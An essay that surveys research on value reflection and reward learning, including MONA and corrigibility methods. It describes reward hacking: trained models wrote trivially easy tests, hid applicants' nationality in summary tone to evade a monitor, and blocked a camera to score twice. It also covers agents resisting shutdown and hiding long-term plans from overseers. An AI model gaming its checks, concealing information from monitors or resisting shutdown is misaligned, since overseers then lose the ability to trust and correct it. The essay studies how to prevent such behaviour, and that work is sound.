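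Whether a person who reasons like this is irrational depends on the cause. Zollman and Dorst compare two people. The first is unstable because, after tails, they take seriously a possibility they had earlier ruled out. A bookmaker can always exploit this person. The second doesn't know their own credences, so they can't work out from their own uncertainty that the coin landed tails. If this person is known to act reliably on their credences, their actions reveal what they believe, and in two of the three betting set-ups they must either correct themselves or lose money. If their actions follow their credences only loosely, the violation can persist, and Zollman and Dorst leave open whether it is irrational.

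Clifton takes the idea of deferring to a better-placed self to its limit in *Whose expected value?* (2025). The essay tries to make sense of a habit among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They often speak of "the" expected value of a charity or a career, as if it were a fact about the world, although in standard theory expected values are matters of opinion. Clifton suggests that "the" expected value is the one an ideal agent would assign, given the same evidence as us but vastly greater powers of reasoning. Let E\* stand for this agent's expectations, which we don't know. Clifton's principle, Ideal Reflection, is that

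E[X] > E[Y] exactly when E[E\*[X]] > E[E\*[Y]].

Suppose a donor initially scores a lobbying campaign at 8 and a malaria programme at 5. She is confident that an ideal reasoner would also give the malaria programme 5. But lobbying has many side effects that she hasn't thought through, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that an ideal reasoner would give the campaign 10 and a 30% chance that they would give it −10. Her expected ideal score for the campaign is 7 − 3 = 4, so she should prefer the malaria programme.

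Here the donor is uncertain about what follows from the evidence she already has. This differs from expecting to learn something new, because the ideal agent has no evidence that she lacks. Clifton thinks that people who consistently asked this question might become much less certain about the effects of their actions. He also worries, citing Carlsmith, that there may be no single correct way to idealise a reasoner. If the donor can't choose between two ideal agents who rank the options differently, the principle leaves her own ranking unsettled.

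### When refining one's values is worth the cost

Thinking can help Tomas even if he can't expect it to raise or lower his estimate on average. Suppose he could extend his flat instead of buying the cottage, and scores the extension at 6. Without further thought he would extend the flat, since he scores the cottage at only 5. If he first thinks for a week, he has an even chance of revising the cottage's score to 8 and buying it, or to 2 and extending the flat. His average result is then (8 + 6)/2 = 7, which is 1 more than if he had extended the flat straight away.

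Suppose another month of thought would then change a score of 8 to 7 or 9, or a score of 2 to 1 or 3. The extra month would be worth nothing, because his estimate would never cross 6 and he would make the same choice as after the first week.

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information about the world never lowers the expected value of a decision. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a related result about refining one's values. A person in their model begins with coarse descriptions of the options and refines one of them, A, by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values they will give to the two versions after thinking, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities they will give them. A condition like V_now = E[V_later] links these to today's value of A:

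U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂)].

The theorem is that refining an option A raises the expected value of a person's choice if A is among their best options. The coarse option is worth an average of its versions, but once the person has refined it, they can choose the better version. Tomas's best option today is the extension, which could be a study or a second bathroom. He expects one to be worth 8 to him and the other 4, but can't yet tell which. The extension is worth 6 if he is equally likely to end up with either, and 8 if he works out which he prefers before he orders the work.

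London and Mohseni assume that the person expects no change, on average, in the value of A, and learns nothing from the decision to think itself. They also give some probability to every range of results, so one version could turn out far better than expected. This is why the gain in their model is always above zero, while Tomas's extra month, with its few possible results, is worth nothing. The person in the model also gains new control over which version they get. If the builder was going to ask Tomas to choose between a study and a bathroom anyway, thinking about it beforehand would gain him much less.

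The basic theorem assumes that thinking is free. London and Mohseni then add a fixed cost for each round of refinement and assume that later rounds bring smaller and smaller gains. The person should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. For example, if successive rounds are worth 1, 0.4 and 0.15 and each costs 0.3, the person should stop after two, with a net gain of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. (London and Mohseni's formula for the stopping time gives one round here, because it numbers the rounds from zero and then leaves out the last worthwhile one.)

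Refinement can also remove a conflict between values. Ines, the nurse whose promotion would help patients but take away her evenings with her children, has no settled way of weighing one against the other. If she thinks about what "accepting the post" could mean, she may find that she could share the job with a colleague and keep her evenings free. If that version is better for patients than declining and no worse for her children, she can choose it over declining without deciding how much each value counts. London and Mohseni prove only that she has some chance of making such a discovery, provided she already considers it possible.

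In London and Mohseni's two-person example, an arborist and a baker both want the same orange. The conflict ends when the two realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni note that this wouldn't happen in chess, where the rules make one player's gain the other's loss however finely the players describe the moves.

The model covers only part of what people mean by reflecting on their values. London and Mohseni describe refinement as specifying more precisely what a person is already committed to, and distinguish it from transformative experiences. Sharing the job would suit Ines as she is now, but the theorem doesn't show that she would gain from a process that made her care less about her children.

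### Noisy forecasts and apparent impatience

A person can usually picture next week better than life ten years from now. Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) shows that this alone can make a perfectly patient person behave as if they cared less about the future.

Let *u* be the true value of a reward that arrives after *t* years. Before thinking about this particular reward, the person knows that rewards of its kind average μ, with variance σ_u². They then imagine receiving it, which gives them an estimate

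s = u + ε,

where ε is random error with mean zero and variance σ_ε². Both *u* and ε follow normal distributions. The best way to combine *s* with the average μ is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The weight on *s* is therefore

D = (1/σ_ε²) / (1/σ_ε² + 1/σ_u²) = 1 / (1 + σ_ε²/σ_u²),

and the person's final estimate is

μ + D(s − μ).

If the imagined reward is very noisy, D is close to 0 and the person's estimate stays near μ. If the imagined reward is accurate, D is close to 1 and the person relies on what they imagine.

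Since the errors average out to zero, the average estimate of a reward worth *u* is μ + D(u − μ). When μ is 0 this is simply D × u, so D works like a discount factor. Gabaix and Laibson pay special attention to the case in which the error variance grows in proportion to the delay. Then

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt),

where α is the error variance for a one-year delay divided by σ_u². This is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern that economists often use to describe impatient behaviour.

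The next table compares a poor forecaster (α = 0.1) with a good one (α = 0.02). Each chooses between an early reward worth 10 and a late one worth 14, five years apart. Neither prefers getting things sooner.

| Forecaster | Years until the rewards | Average estimate of the early reward | Average estimate of the late reward | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 and 6 | 9.09 | 8.75 | early |
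| Poor | 11 and 16 | 4.76 | 5.38 | late |
| Good | 1 and 6 | 9.80 | 12.50 | late |
| Good | 11 and 16 | 8.20 | 10.61 | late |

The good forecaster looks more patient than the poor one, although both care equally about the future. The poor forecaster also plans to wait for the late reward when both rewards are far off, but switches to the early one when it is a year away. People who switch because of weak self-control may want to bind themselves to the original plan. Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster doesn't want to, because the later decision rests on better information.

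This reversal is consistent with V_now = E[V_later]. The early reward's estimate rises from 4.76 to 9.09, but only someone who knows that the reward is worth 10 can predict the rise. The forecaster thinks the estimate is equally likely to fall. Before they imagine the reward, the estimate they will reach has mean μ and variance Dσ_u². Better forecasting increases the variance without changing the mean, so the estimate can move further from μ in either direction.

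Poor foresight can therefore make people overvalue future rewards as well as undervalue them. If rewards of this kind average 10, a reward worth only 4 gets an average estimate of 10 − 6D, which is 7 when D is one half, so the forecaster expects too much from it. In either case, poor foresight makes people's choices respond less strongly to differences between distant rewards.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that apparent impatience depends on how well the chooser understands the choice. Monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but by very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. Older workers who were taught about the benefits of claiming Social Security later were four percentage points less likely to retire early over the following year. Neither result rules out genuine impatience, which Gabaix and Laibson say can exist alongside the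 apparent kind. But someone who chooses the early reward today may well want to wait for the late one on reflection, even if what they care about hasn't changed.

### Experiments on revised choices

In theory, reflection should reduce errors without moving people in a predictable direction. Two experiments tested what people do when they see that their own choices conflict.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The participants first considered six rules that economists regard as basic to rational choice under risk. Under one rule, if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. For each rule, participants could let it make a relevant choice for them or make the choice themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. To test whether participants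 would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one. About 85% adopted each genuine rule, compared with about 10% for the opposites.

The participants then chose between lotteries in 33 problems, many of which had produced violations in earlier studies. Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

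Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. For example, someone might have picked a 20% chance of $10 when the alternatives were a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but picked the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery wasn't offered. Participants could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

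| Response to a conflict | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the lottery choices | 13% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% |
| Other changes | about 3% |

When people resolved a conflict by changing either the rule or their choices, but not both, they kept the rule nearly four times out of five. This suggests that many of their original choices were mistakes by their own standards. But more than a third of the conflicts remained even when people saw the rule and their choices together on one screen. Some participants may not have understood the conflict or cared enough to fix it, and others may have liked the rule in general but not in that case.

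In a shorter online version covering one of the rules, people who scored lower on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule. They may have had more mistakes to correct, or been more willing to accept any rule they were shown. The responses alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In the other experiment, reported in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell students made hypothetical investment choices for their retirement. The same choice appeared in several forms. One form might offer a 25% chance of a large income, and another an even chance of reaching a second even chance of that income. The students later saw pairs of their answers side by side and could change either, both or neither. About half of these pairs were already consistent, so the researchers could use them to measure how often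 people change an answer just because someone asks about it again. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

The students who returned revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so being asked again explains little of the change. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between different forms of the same choice fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%. Cycles, in which someone prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

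Reconsidering did not reduce one kind of inconsistency, in which the students sometimes chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed outcomes that could have happened but hadn't. Someone who has just missed a large gain may care about it, though an economist may call it irrelevant. The students' reflection gives no sign that these choices were mistakes.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a standard model of attitudes to risk. The random variation in students' answers fell by 70% between their first choices and the end of the second session, but there was no evidence of a systematic change in how much risk they wanted to take. This is what one would expect if their first answers were noisy but unbiased. However, the estimates of average risk aversion were imprecise, and the choices involved no real money.

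A weakness of both experiments is that people who see two of their answers side by side may guess that the researchers want the answers to match. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk (2026)* describes Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and a rival one as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". The opposite rules and the consistent pairs show that participants did not simply agree to everything, but they can't show that people would have reached the same answers by thinking about the choices on their own.

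### Consistency without accuracy

Reflection may make answers more consistent but less accurate. Suppose someone considers a two-answer question 25 separate times and goes with the majority. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, because the wrong answer is tempting, the majority is right about 15% of the time. In both cases, two people would agree 52% of the time if each considered the question once and 74% of the time if each used this method, so the rise in agreement doesn't show whether their answers became more accurate.

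The same calculation applies to a language model that answers a question many times and reports the most common answer. A single long chain of reasoning is different because each step depends on the ones before it, so later steps can either correct an early mistake or build on it.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, considered how longer reasoning could change an AI system's aims as well as its answers. They imagined a system that pursues a goal through plans and sub-plans. To do long tasks well, it must notice when a plan has stopped working and "step back" to the level above. Ideally, it steps back when planning again from some higher level, with what it now knows, would change what it does next. But a system that follows this rule everywhere will also re-examine its highest-level aims whenever doing so would change its behaviour.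 If its good behaviour depends on an aim that it would abandon on examination, getting better at planning could make it abandon that aim.

The researchers tested stepping back with quadratic equations, which can sometimes be solved by factoring and always by a formula. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, had to start by factoring equations that don't factor neatly. The researchers recorded when each model switched to the formula. They also interrupted its work at regular intervals to ask whether it should switch, letting it either reason at length or answer in one word. A model that stepped back perfectly would switch as soon as careful thought favoured switching. Comparing the reasoned answers with the one-word answers tests how well a quick judgement can stand in for careful thought.

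Another of their experiments used preference cycles to measure how strongly the same two models tended towards stable preferences on reflection. Lucassen and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models showed more of both risk factors, stepping back more as the rule recommends and having less stable preferences. These are early results from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and giving up on factoring is very different from giving up an aim.

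Lucassen and colleagues call a preference unstable if the system would choose to change it after examining it. By that definition, the Cornell students who removed cycles from their choices also had unstable preferences, yet Benjamin and colleagues count those changes as corrections. The students' choices became less contradictory, with no clear change in their attitude to risk. The AI system that Lucassen and colleagues worry about would give up an aim that its developers were relying on. Telling such a change from a correction requires knowing which preferences changed and in what direction, as well as how many.

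## Learning goals from short-term judgements

An observer needs to know a person's original aim to tell a correction from a change of aim. Usually the only evidence is what the person has chosen, or what they have said about a few steps of behaviour, so the observer has to infer what the person wants in the long run from their judgements about the near future.

AI developers rely on such reasoning whenever they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, or two replies from a chatbot, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The developers then train the agent to maximise this reward. The learned reward function depends on the assumptions built into the algorithm about how people judge a clip.

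### Three ways to compare two clips

Suppose a clip starts in situation s₀ and ends in situation s_T, and let R be the total reward the agent collects in between. Let V(s) be the person's estimate of the reward still to come from situation *s*, and V\*(s) the reward still to come if the agent does as well as possible from there. The person might score the clip in three ways:

- by partial return, R;
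- by bootstrapped return, R + V(s_T);
- by regret, counted negatively: R + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀).

Partial return counts only the reward within the clip. Bootstrapped return adds the reward the person expects to follow, much as a chess program evaluates the position where its search stops. Regret is how far the agent has fallen short of the best it could have done since the clip began, so a perfect clip has zero regret.

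The regret formula above assumes that actions have certain outcomes. When chance is involved, the regret model leaves out luck. It adds up the advantage of each action,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action *a* and acting perfectly afterwards. The best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. A gambler who takes an excellent bet and loses has no regret in this sense.

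People don't always choose the clip with the higher score, so each model turns the scores S₁ and S₂ into a probability of choosing the first clip:

1 / (1 + e^(S₂ − S₁)).

Suppose a hiker wants to get home along a straight path, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip X, the hiker starts 3 steps from home and walks 2 steps away from it. In clip Y, the hiker starts 10 steps from home and walks 2 steps towards it. The viewer knows the path, so V and V\* both equal minus the number of steps from home.

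| Score | Clip X | Clip Y | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 5 = −7 | −2 − 8 = −10 | X, 95% |
| Negative regret | −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 | −2 − 8 + 10 = 0 | Y, 98% |

Bootstrapped return ranks X higher because that hiker ends up closer to home, while regret ranks Y higher because that hiker walked the right way. A viewer could reasonably choose either, depending on whether they thought the question was about the hiker's situation or decisions. The two models agree if both clips start in the same place, outcomes are certain and the viewer's estimates are correct. If both clips also run until the hiker gets home, all three models agree, since nothing is left to estimate.

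Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, favour the regret model. They cite their earlier finding that it fitted a set of human choices better than partial return, the usual assumption in RLHF. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, argue for bootstrapped return because it allows for people being wrong about the world.

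### Reading regret as reward

Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm looks for a function *g* that gives each action a number, so that the clip with the higher total tends to be the one people chose. This function doesn't have to be a reward. If people's choices depend on total advantage, the function that explains them best is the advantage function, A\*. The developers then mistake a measure of how good each step is compared with the best alternative for the reward that step brings.

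With a perfectly learned function, the mistake does no harm. For the hiker, a step towards home has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, because it adds two steps to the journey, each with a reward of −1. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards can never total more than 0, and it gets 0 only by walking straight home. In general, the best action in every situation has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so the highest possible total is 0. The agent gets this total by always taking the best action, however much it discounts the future.

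Harm comes from errors in *g*. One such error is adding the same number to every step, which can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length because it raises both totals equally and changes no predicted choice. Suppose the algorithm learns the hiker's advantages plus 1.5. A step towards home counts as 1.5 and a step away as −0.5, so walking one step away and one step back earns 1. An agent that maximises its total will pace back and forth forever instead of going home.

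A negative error in advantage estimates can make an agent stop too early. Suppose a night guard should stay at their post, which has an advantage of 0 each hour, and walking off the job has an advantage of −5. If the algorithm underestimates every advantage by 0.5, staying gets −0.5 each hour and leaving gets −5.5 once. Over more than eleven hours, staying has a lower total than leaving, so the agent leaves.

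Knox and colleagues found this pattern in small simulated grid worlds. Across 1,080 training runs, whether the best loop (a path that returns to its starting point) had a positive or negative total largely predicted whether treating the learned function as a reward would hurt performance. Including clips that continue after the task is over, when nothing more happens, reduced the problem by tying the finished state to zero. The simplest remedy was to have the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage at each step, instead of adding up the advantages. A constant error doesn't affect this choice because it doesn't change which action is highest. The hiker with the extra 1.5 still prefers a step towards home to a step away. In these experiments, this method also needed no further training and did better than every method that ran reinforcement learning on the learned function.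 The simulated people judged clips exactly as the regret model assumes, so the results don't show how well the remedy works with real people.

Knox and colleagues use this result to explain why chatbot training can treat each reply separately. Developers typically learn a score for single replies and then train the chatbot to make each reply score well, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This would be arbitrary if the scores were rewards, because a good reply can make later replies better. If the scores are advantages, the method works for a different reason from the one its designers gave, because the raters have already considered where each reply leads and the chatbot only has to give the best one.

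### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that the person knows the best way to act. Marklund and Van Roy show how this assumption can mislead an observer, using a grid in which an agent should reach a treasure quickly. Each step carries a penalty of 1. In clip A, the agent takes one step to the left edge, and in clip B, it takes two steps on another route. A person will prefer A if they believe that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, but will prefer B if they believe that the left edge is a dead end.

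Suppose the left edge is a dead end, but the person thinks otherwise and chooses A. An AI system that knows the map and assumes the person knows it too cannot explain this choice as a mistake about the route. Using the regret model, it concludes that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. If it acts on that conclusion, it may go to the left edge and stay there.

With bootstrapped return, the system can explain the choice by a mistaken V and leave the reward function *r* unchanged. Given enough comparisons, it can separate V from *r*. When two clips end in the same place, V(s_T) cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Someone who prefers a short route to the left edge over a long one shows that steps have negative reward, whatever they believe about the edge. Choices between clips that have the same rewards but end in different places reveal how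 the person estimates the value of those places.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that they imagine every future using the same beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the world works and how the agent will act. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions *r* and V explains all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, *r* correctly ranks whole futures.

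The method also works if people judge by partial return, since the algorithm can then find a constant V. But an algorithm that assumes partial return or regret will generally learn the wrong goal from people who judge by bootstrapped return. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, their method recovered the reward function even when the simulated person had false beliefs.

The theorem applies only if the person believes that a clip has no lasting effect on how often each situation occurs in the very long run. Marklund and Van Roy can relax this requirement a little by adding imaginary situations to the model. But in serious decisions, people often care most about a step because they think nobody can undo it, and judgements about such steps are the hardest to fit into this framework.

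An observer who can separate a person's goals from their beliefs can do part of that person's reflection for them. Suppose an observer knew how Ines, the nurse offered a promotion, weighed her patients against her evenings at home. They could correct her estimate of how much good the job would do. But if thinking about the job would change those weights, the observer couldn't predict it, because her choices so far don't reflect that change.

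### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that confusing reward with value can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though an agent that gets credit for useful intermediate steps might be expected to learn faster. In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

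Their main example has three situations, which can stand for a person's days at home, at the airport and on holiday. A day at home is worth 0, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 100. Someone at home who tries to travel has a 1% chance each day of getting to the airport. From there, they can go on holiday the next day or stay at the airport, and after a day on holiday they go home. Always trying to travel gives a cycle of about 102 days worth 99 in total, or 0.97 a day. The worst policy is to reach the airport and stay there, which gives −1 a day.

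Being at the airport is unpleasant but valuable, because a holiday comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*.

The next table mixes in 3% of the value, so β = 0.03. The values are relative to being at home.

| Situation | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
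|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airport | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Holiday | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The learned reward averages about 1.0 a day for the cycle of travelling and 1.9 a day for staying at the airport, so an agent that maximises it never takes the holiday. In this example, a degree of conflation above about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the same thing happens if the final reward is large enough and reaching the airport is unlikely enough.

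Ordinary reward learning can produce much more than 3%. Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return, the algorithm assumes partial return, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same situation. The reward at the start is the same for both, so people choose by the value of the situation each step leads to. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns V, up to a constant, and treats it as a reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

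Conflation is most harmful when the really good situations are rare and the useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues expect this in many realistic settings, but their theorem covers only the three-situation example. They also doubt that real errors would have exactly the form (1 − β)r + βV\*.

This is compatible with the finding by Knox and colleagues that treating advantage as reward does no harm if the advantages are accurate, because value describes a situation and advantage describes a choice. An agent rewarded for the value of being at the airport can collect 97.1 every day it stays there. An agent that adds up advantages leaves, because staying has an advantage of about −1.97: it loses 1 and gives up a day of the usual 0.97.

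An agent that doesn't sum values over time would also leave the airport. It compares the values of the two places it could be tomorrow, 99.0 for the holiday and 97.1 for the airport, and chooses the holiday. The learned values correctly guide the next step, and lead to wrong choices only when the agent optimises their sum over time.

### Training on approval of each step

Act-based agents, which choose each action according to the user's short-term preferences, use judgements in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were most worried about hacks that need several steps, each useless without the others, because people may not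 notice what the early steps are for.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with a judgement:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval of an overseer who considers how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not look at what actually happens later. If an early step makes a later hack possible, the reward from the hack is not credited to that step, so training doesn't use it to encourage the step. The agent might still take the step if the overseer approved of it.

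Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. The first two use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and have two steps each.

In the coding environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, and the program's score depends on how many tests it passes. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it hadn't seen. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured score was lower.

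In the loan environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow is positive or negative predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income barely above her expenses, it wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible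 without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid it. The researchers suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training, so the hiding may have had little to do with the monitor.

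The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing both in and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results of a neural network version. The ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the task properly 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. In this environment, however, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task correctly, so the agent only had to follow good advice.

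### What the overseer has to notice

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback in each environment, so the difference in results comes from ignoring later rewards. But the feedback still has to favour the right early step, or at least not favour the wrong one. The MONA model didn't write easy tests, even though easy tests are correct and a score for correctness alone gives no reason to avoid them. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said he thought the language model doing the scoring also slightly favoured thorough tests, as a person would. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The coding result therefore depends partly on an overseer that marks down suspiciously easy tests without knowing what they are for.

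MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The coding model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test and its answer, and the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this. More generally, an agent has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to check than a long plan, provided the designers make the steps small enough.

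The overseer can also know too much about results. In another loan experiment, the researchers based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading it. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to that tone. The approval was supposed to be a forecast, but using the copy's decision made it a measurement of the outcome, which restored the incentive to cheat.

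Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step.
2. The overseer judges how useful the step is if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
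5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first two options differ in who is assumed to make the remaining moves, as do the different meanings of "probability of winning". Under the first, the overseer approves only of positions that they could play well themselves, which rules out a good step if only the agent could find the follow-up. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the best choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

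With the third option, a better forecast can make things worse. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary contains a hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and raise the price. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would score so well. Filan described a dangerous middle range of knowledge, in which the overseer foresees the high score but doesn't understand how the step produces it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the step for that reason, and one who understands exactly how the step produces it will reject the step.

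Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-sighted training in 2020. In his example, as Filan retold it, an AI system writes a book, and a person approves of the first paragraph after imagining how the book will turn out. If they imagine a bestseller and don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI, their approval rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan. Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the most approval even under MONA, but he thought training was much less likely to find it, because each early step would have to look at least as good to the person as an honest alternative. Filan answered that small steps might also lead to such a policy, if each one made the person slightly more inclined to approve. Lindner conceded that he had no argument against this and said the question was how likely such steps are.

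These experiments test whether judging single actions can keep an agent away from plans its overseer doesn't understand, which is one claim behind act-based agents. They don't test whether an agent can learn what people would prefer after long reflection. The judgements came from language models with narrow instructions and from a value function, and nobody compared them with people's considered opinions.

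### Foresight no better than the overseer's

In the game of three moves, suppose an overseer bases its approval on the value function, which gives taking the queen a higher value than the quiet move. A fully trained MONA agent takes the queen and loses, even if it could easily search the whole game and see that the quiet move wins. Searching would help only if the agent could use the result to change the overseer's mind before the overseer judged the move. Farquhar and colleagues mention letting an agent explain its actions first, but warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely.

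The designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over a few steps. The agent then maximises the reward it collects over those steps plus the overseer's approval at the end, as in a lookahead search where the overseer evaluates the leaves. But a longer horizon also allows hacks that the agent can complete within it. In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that was long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

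Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA might never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks people could still find and fix, and see it as a method for systems that people can no longer check.

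Lindner doesn't think relying on an overseer's approval limits MONA to human performance. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is good even though he would never have thought of it himself, so an agent could propose better ideas than its overseer and still have them approved. This works when the overseer's main weakness is finding good options. It would help less in Go, where anyone can list the legal moves but judging them is difficult.

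Two later papers try to reduce MONA's dependence on a perfect or human judge. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with the difference between two learned estimates: the chance that a step belongs to proper play and the chance that it belongs to cheating. In Heath's best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to push boxes and had little chance to discover the trick with the camera, so the absence of cheating is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

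In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that approval makes up for only part of what an agent loses by being short-sighted. Hudson instead proposes rewarding each action with the long-run value the agent itself predicts for it, with the aim of making the agent accept changes to its goal, including being switched off. The agent predicts this value assuming it could ignore any such change without penalty, and it gets a small bonus for accepting changes anyway.

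Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch carries a penalty of 1, and the bonus is 0.1. Suppose also that someone will want to stop the agent partway through.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, ignore the stop request | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, obey the stop request | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore requests | 9 | 9 |
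| Unplug the switch, obey requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent does the task and stops when someone asks it to. It has no reason to unplug the switch, because its reward is calculated as if it would lose nothing by ignoring a request. Hudson proved that this works for a wide class of goals and tested it in two grid worlds. The method doesn't protect against unplugging when the agent would lose nothing by it, so the designers have to make sure that interference lowers its reward.

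Hudson's agent keeps its foresight because that foresight comes from the agent itself. For the same reason, the method doesn't serve MONA's purpose, which is to prevent plans that nobody would notice. If the original reward favours blocking the camera, the predicted long-run value favours it too, and the transformed agent will block the camera until someone notices and corrects its goal.

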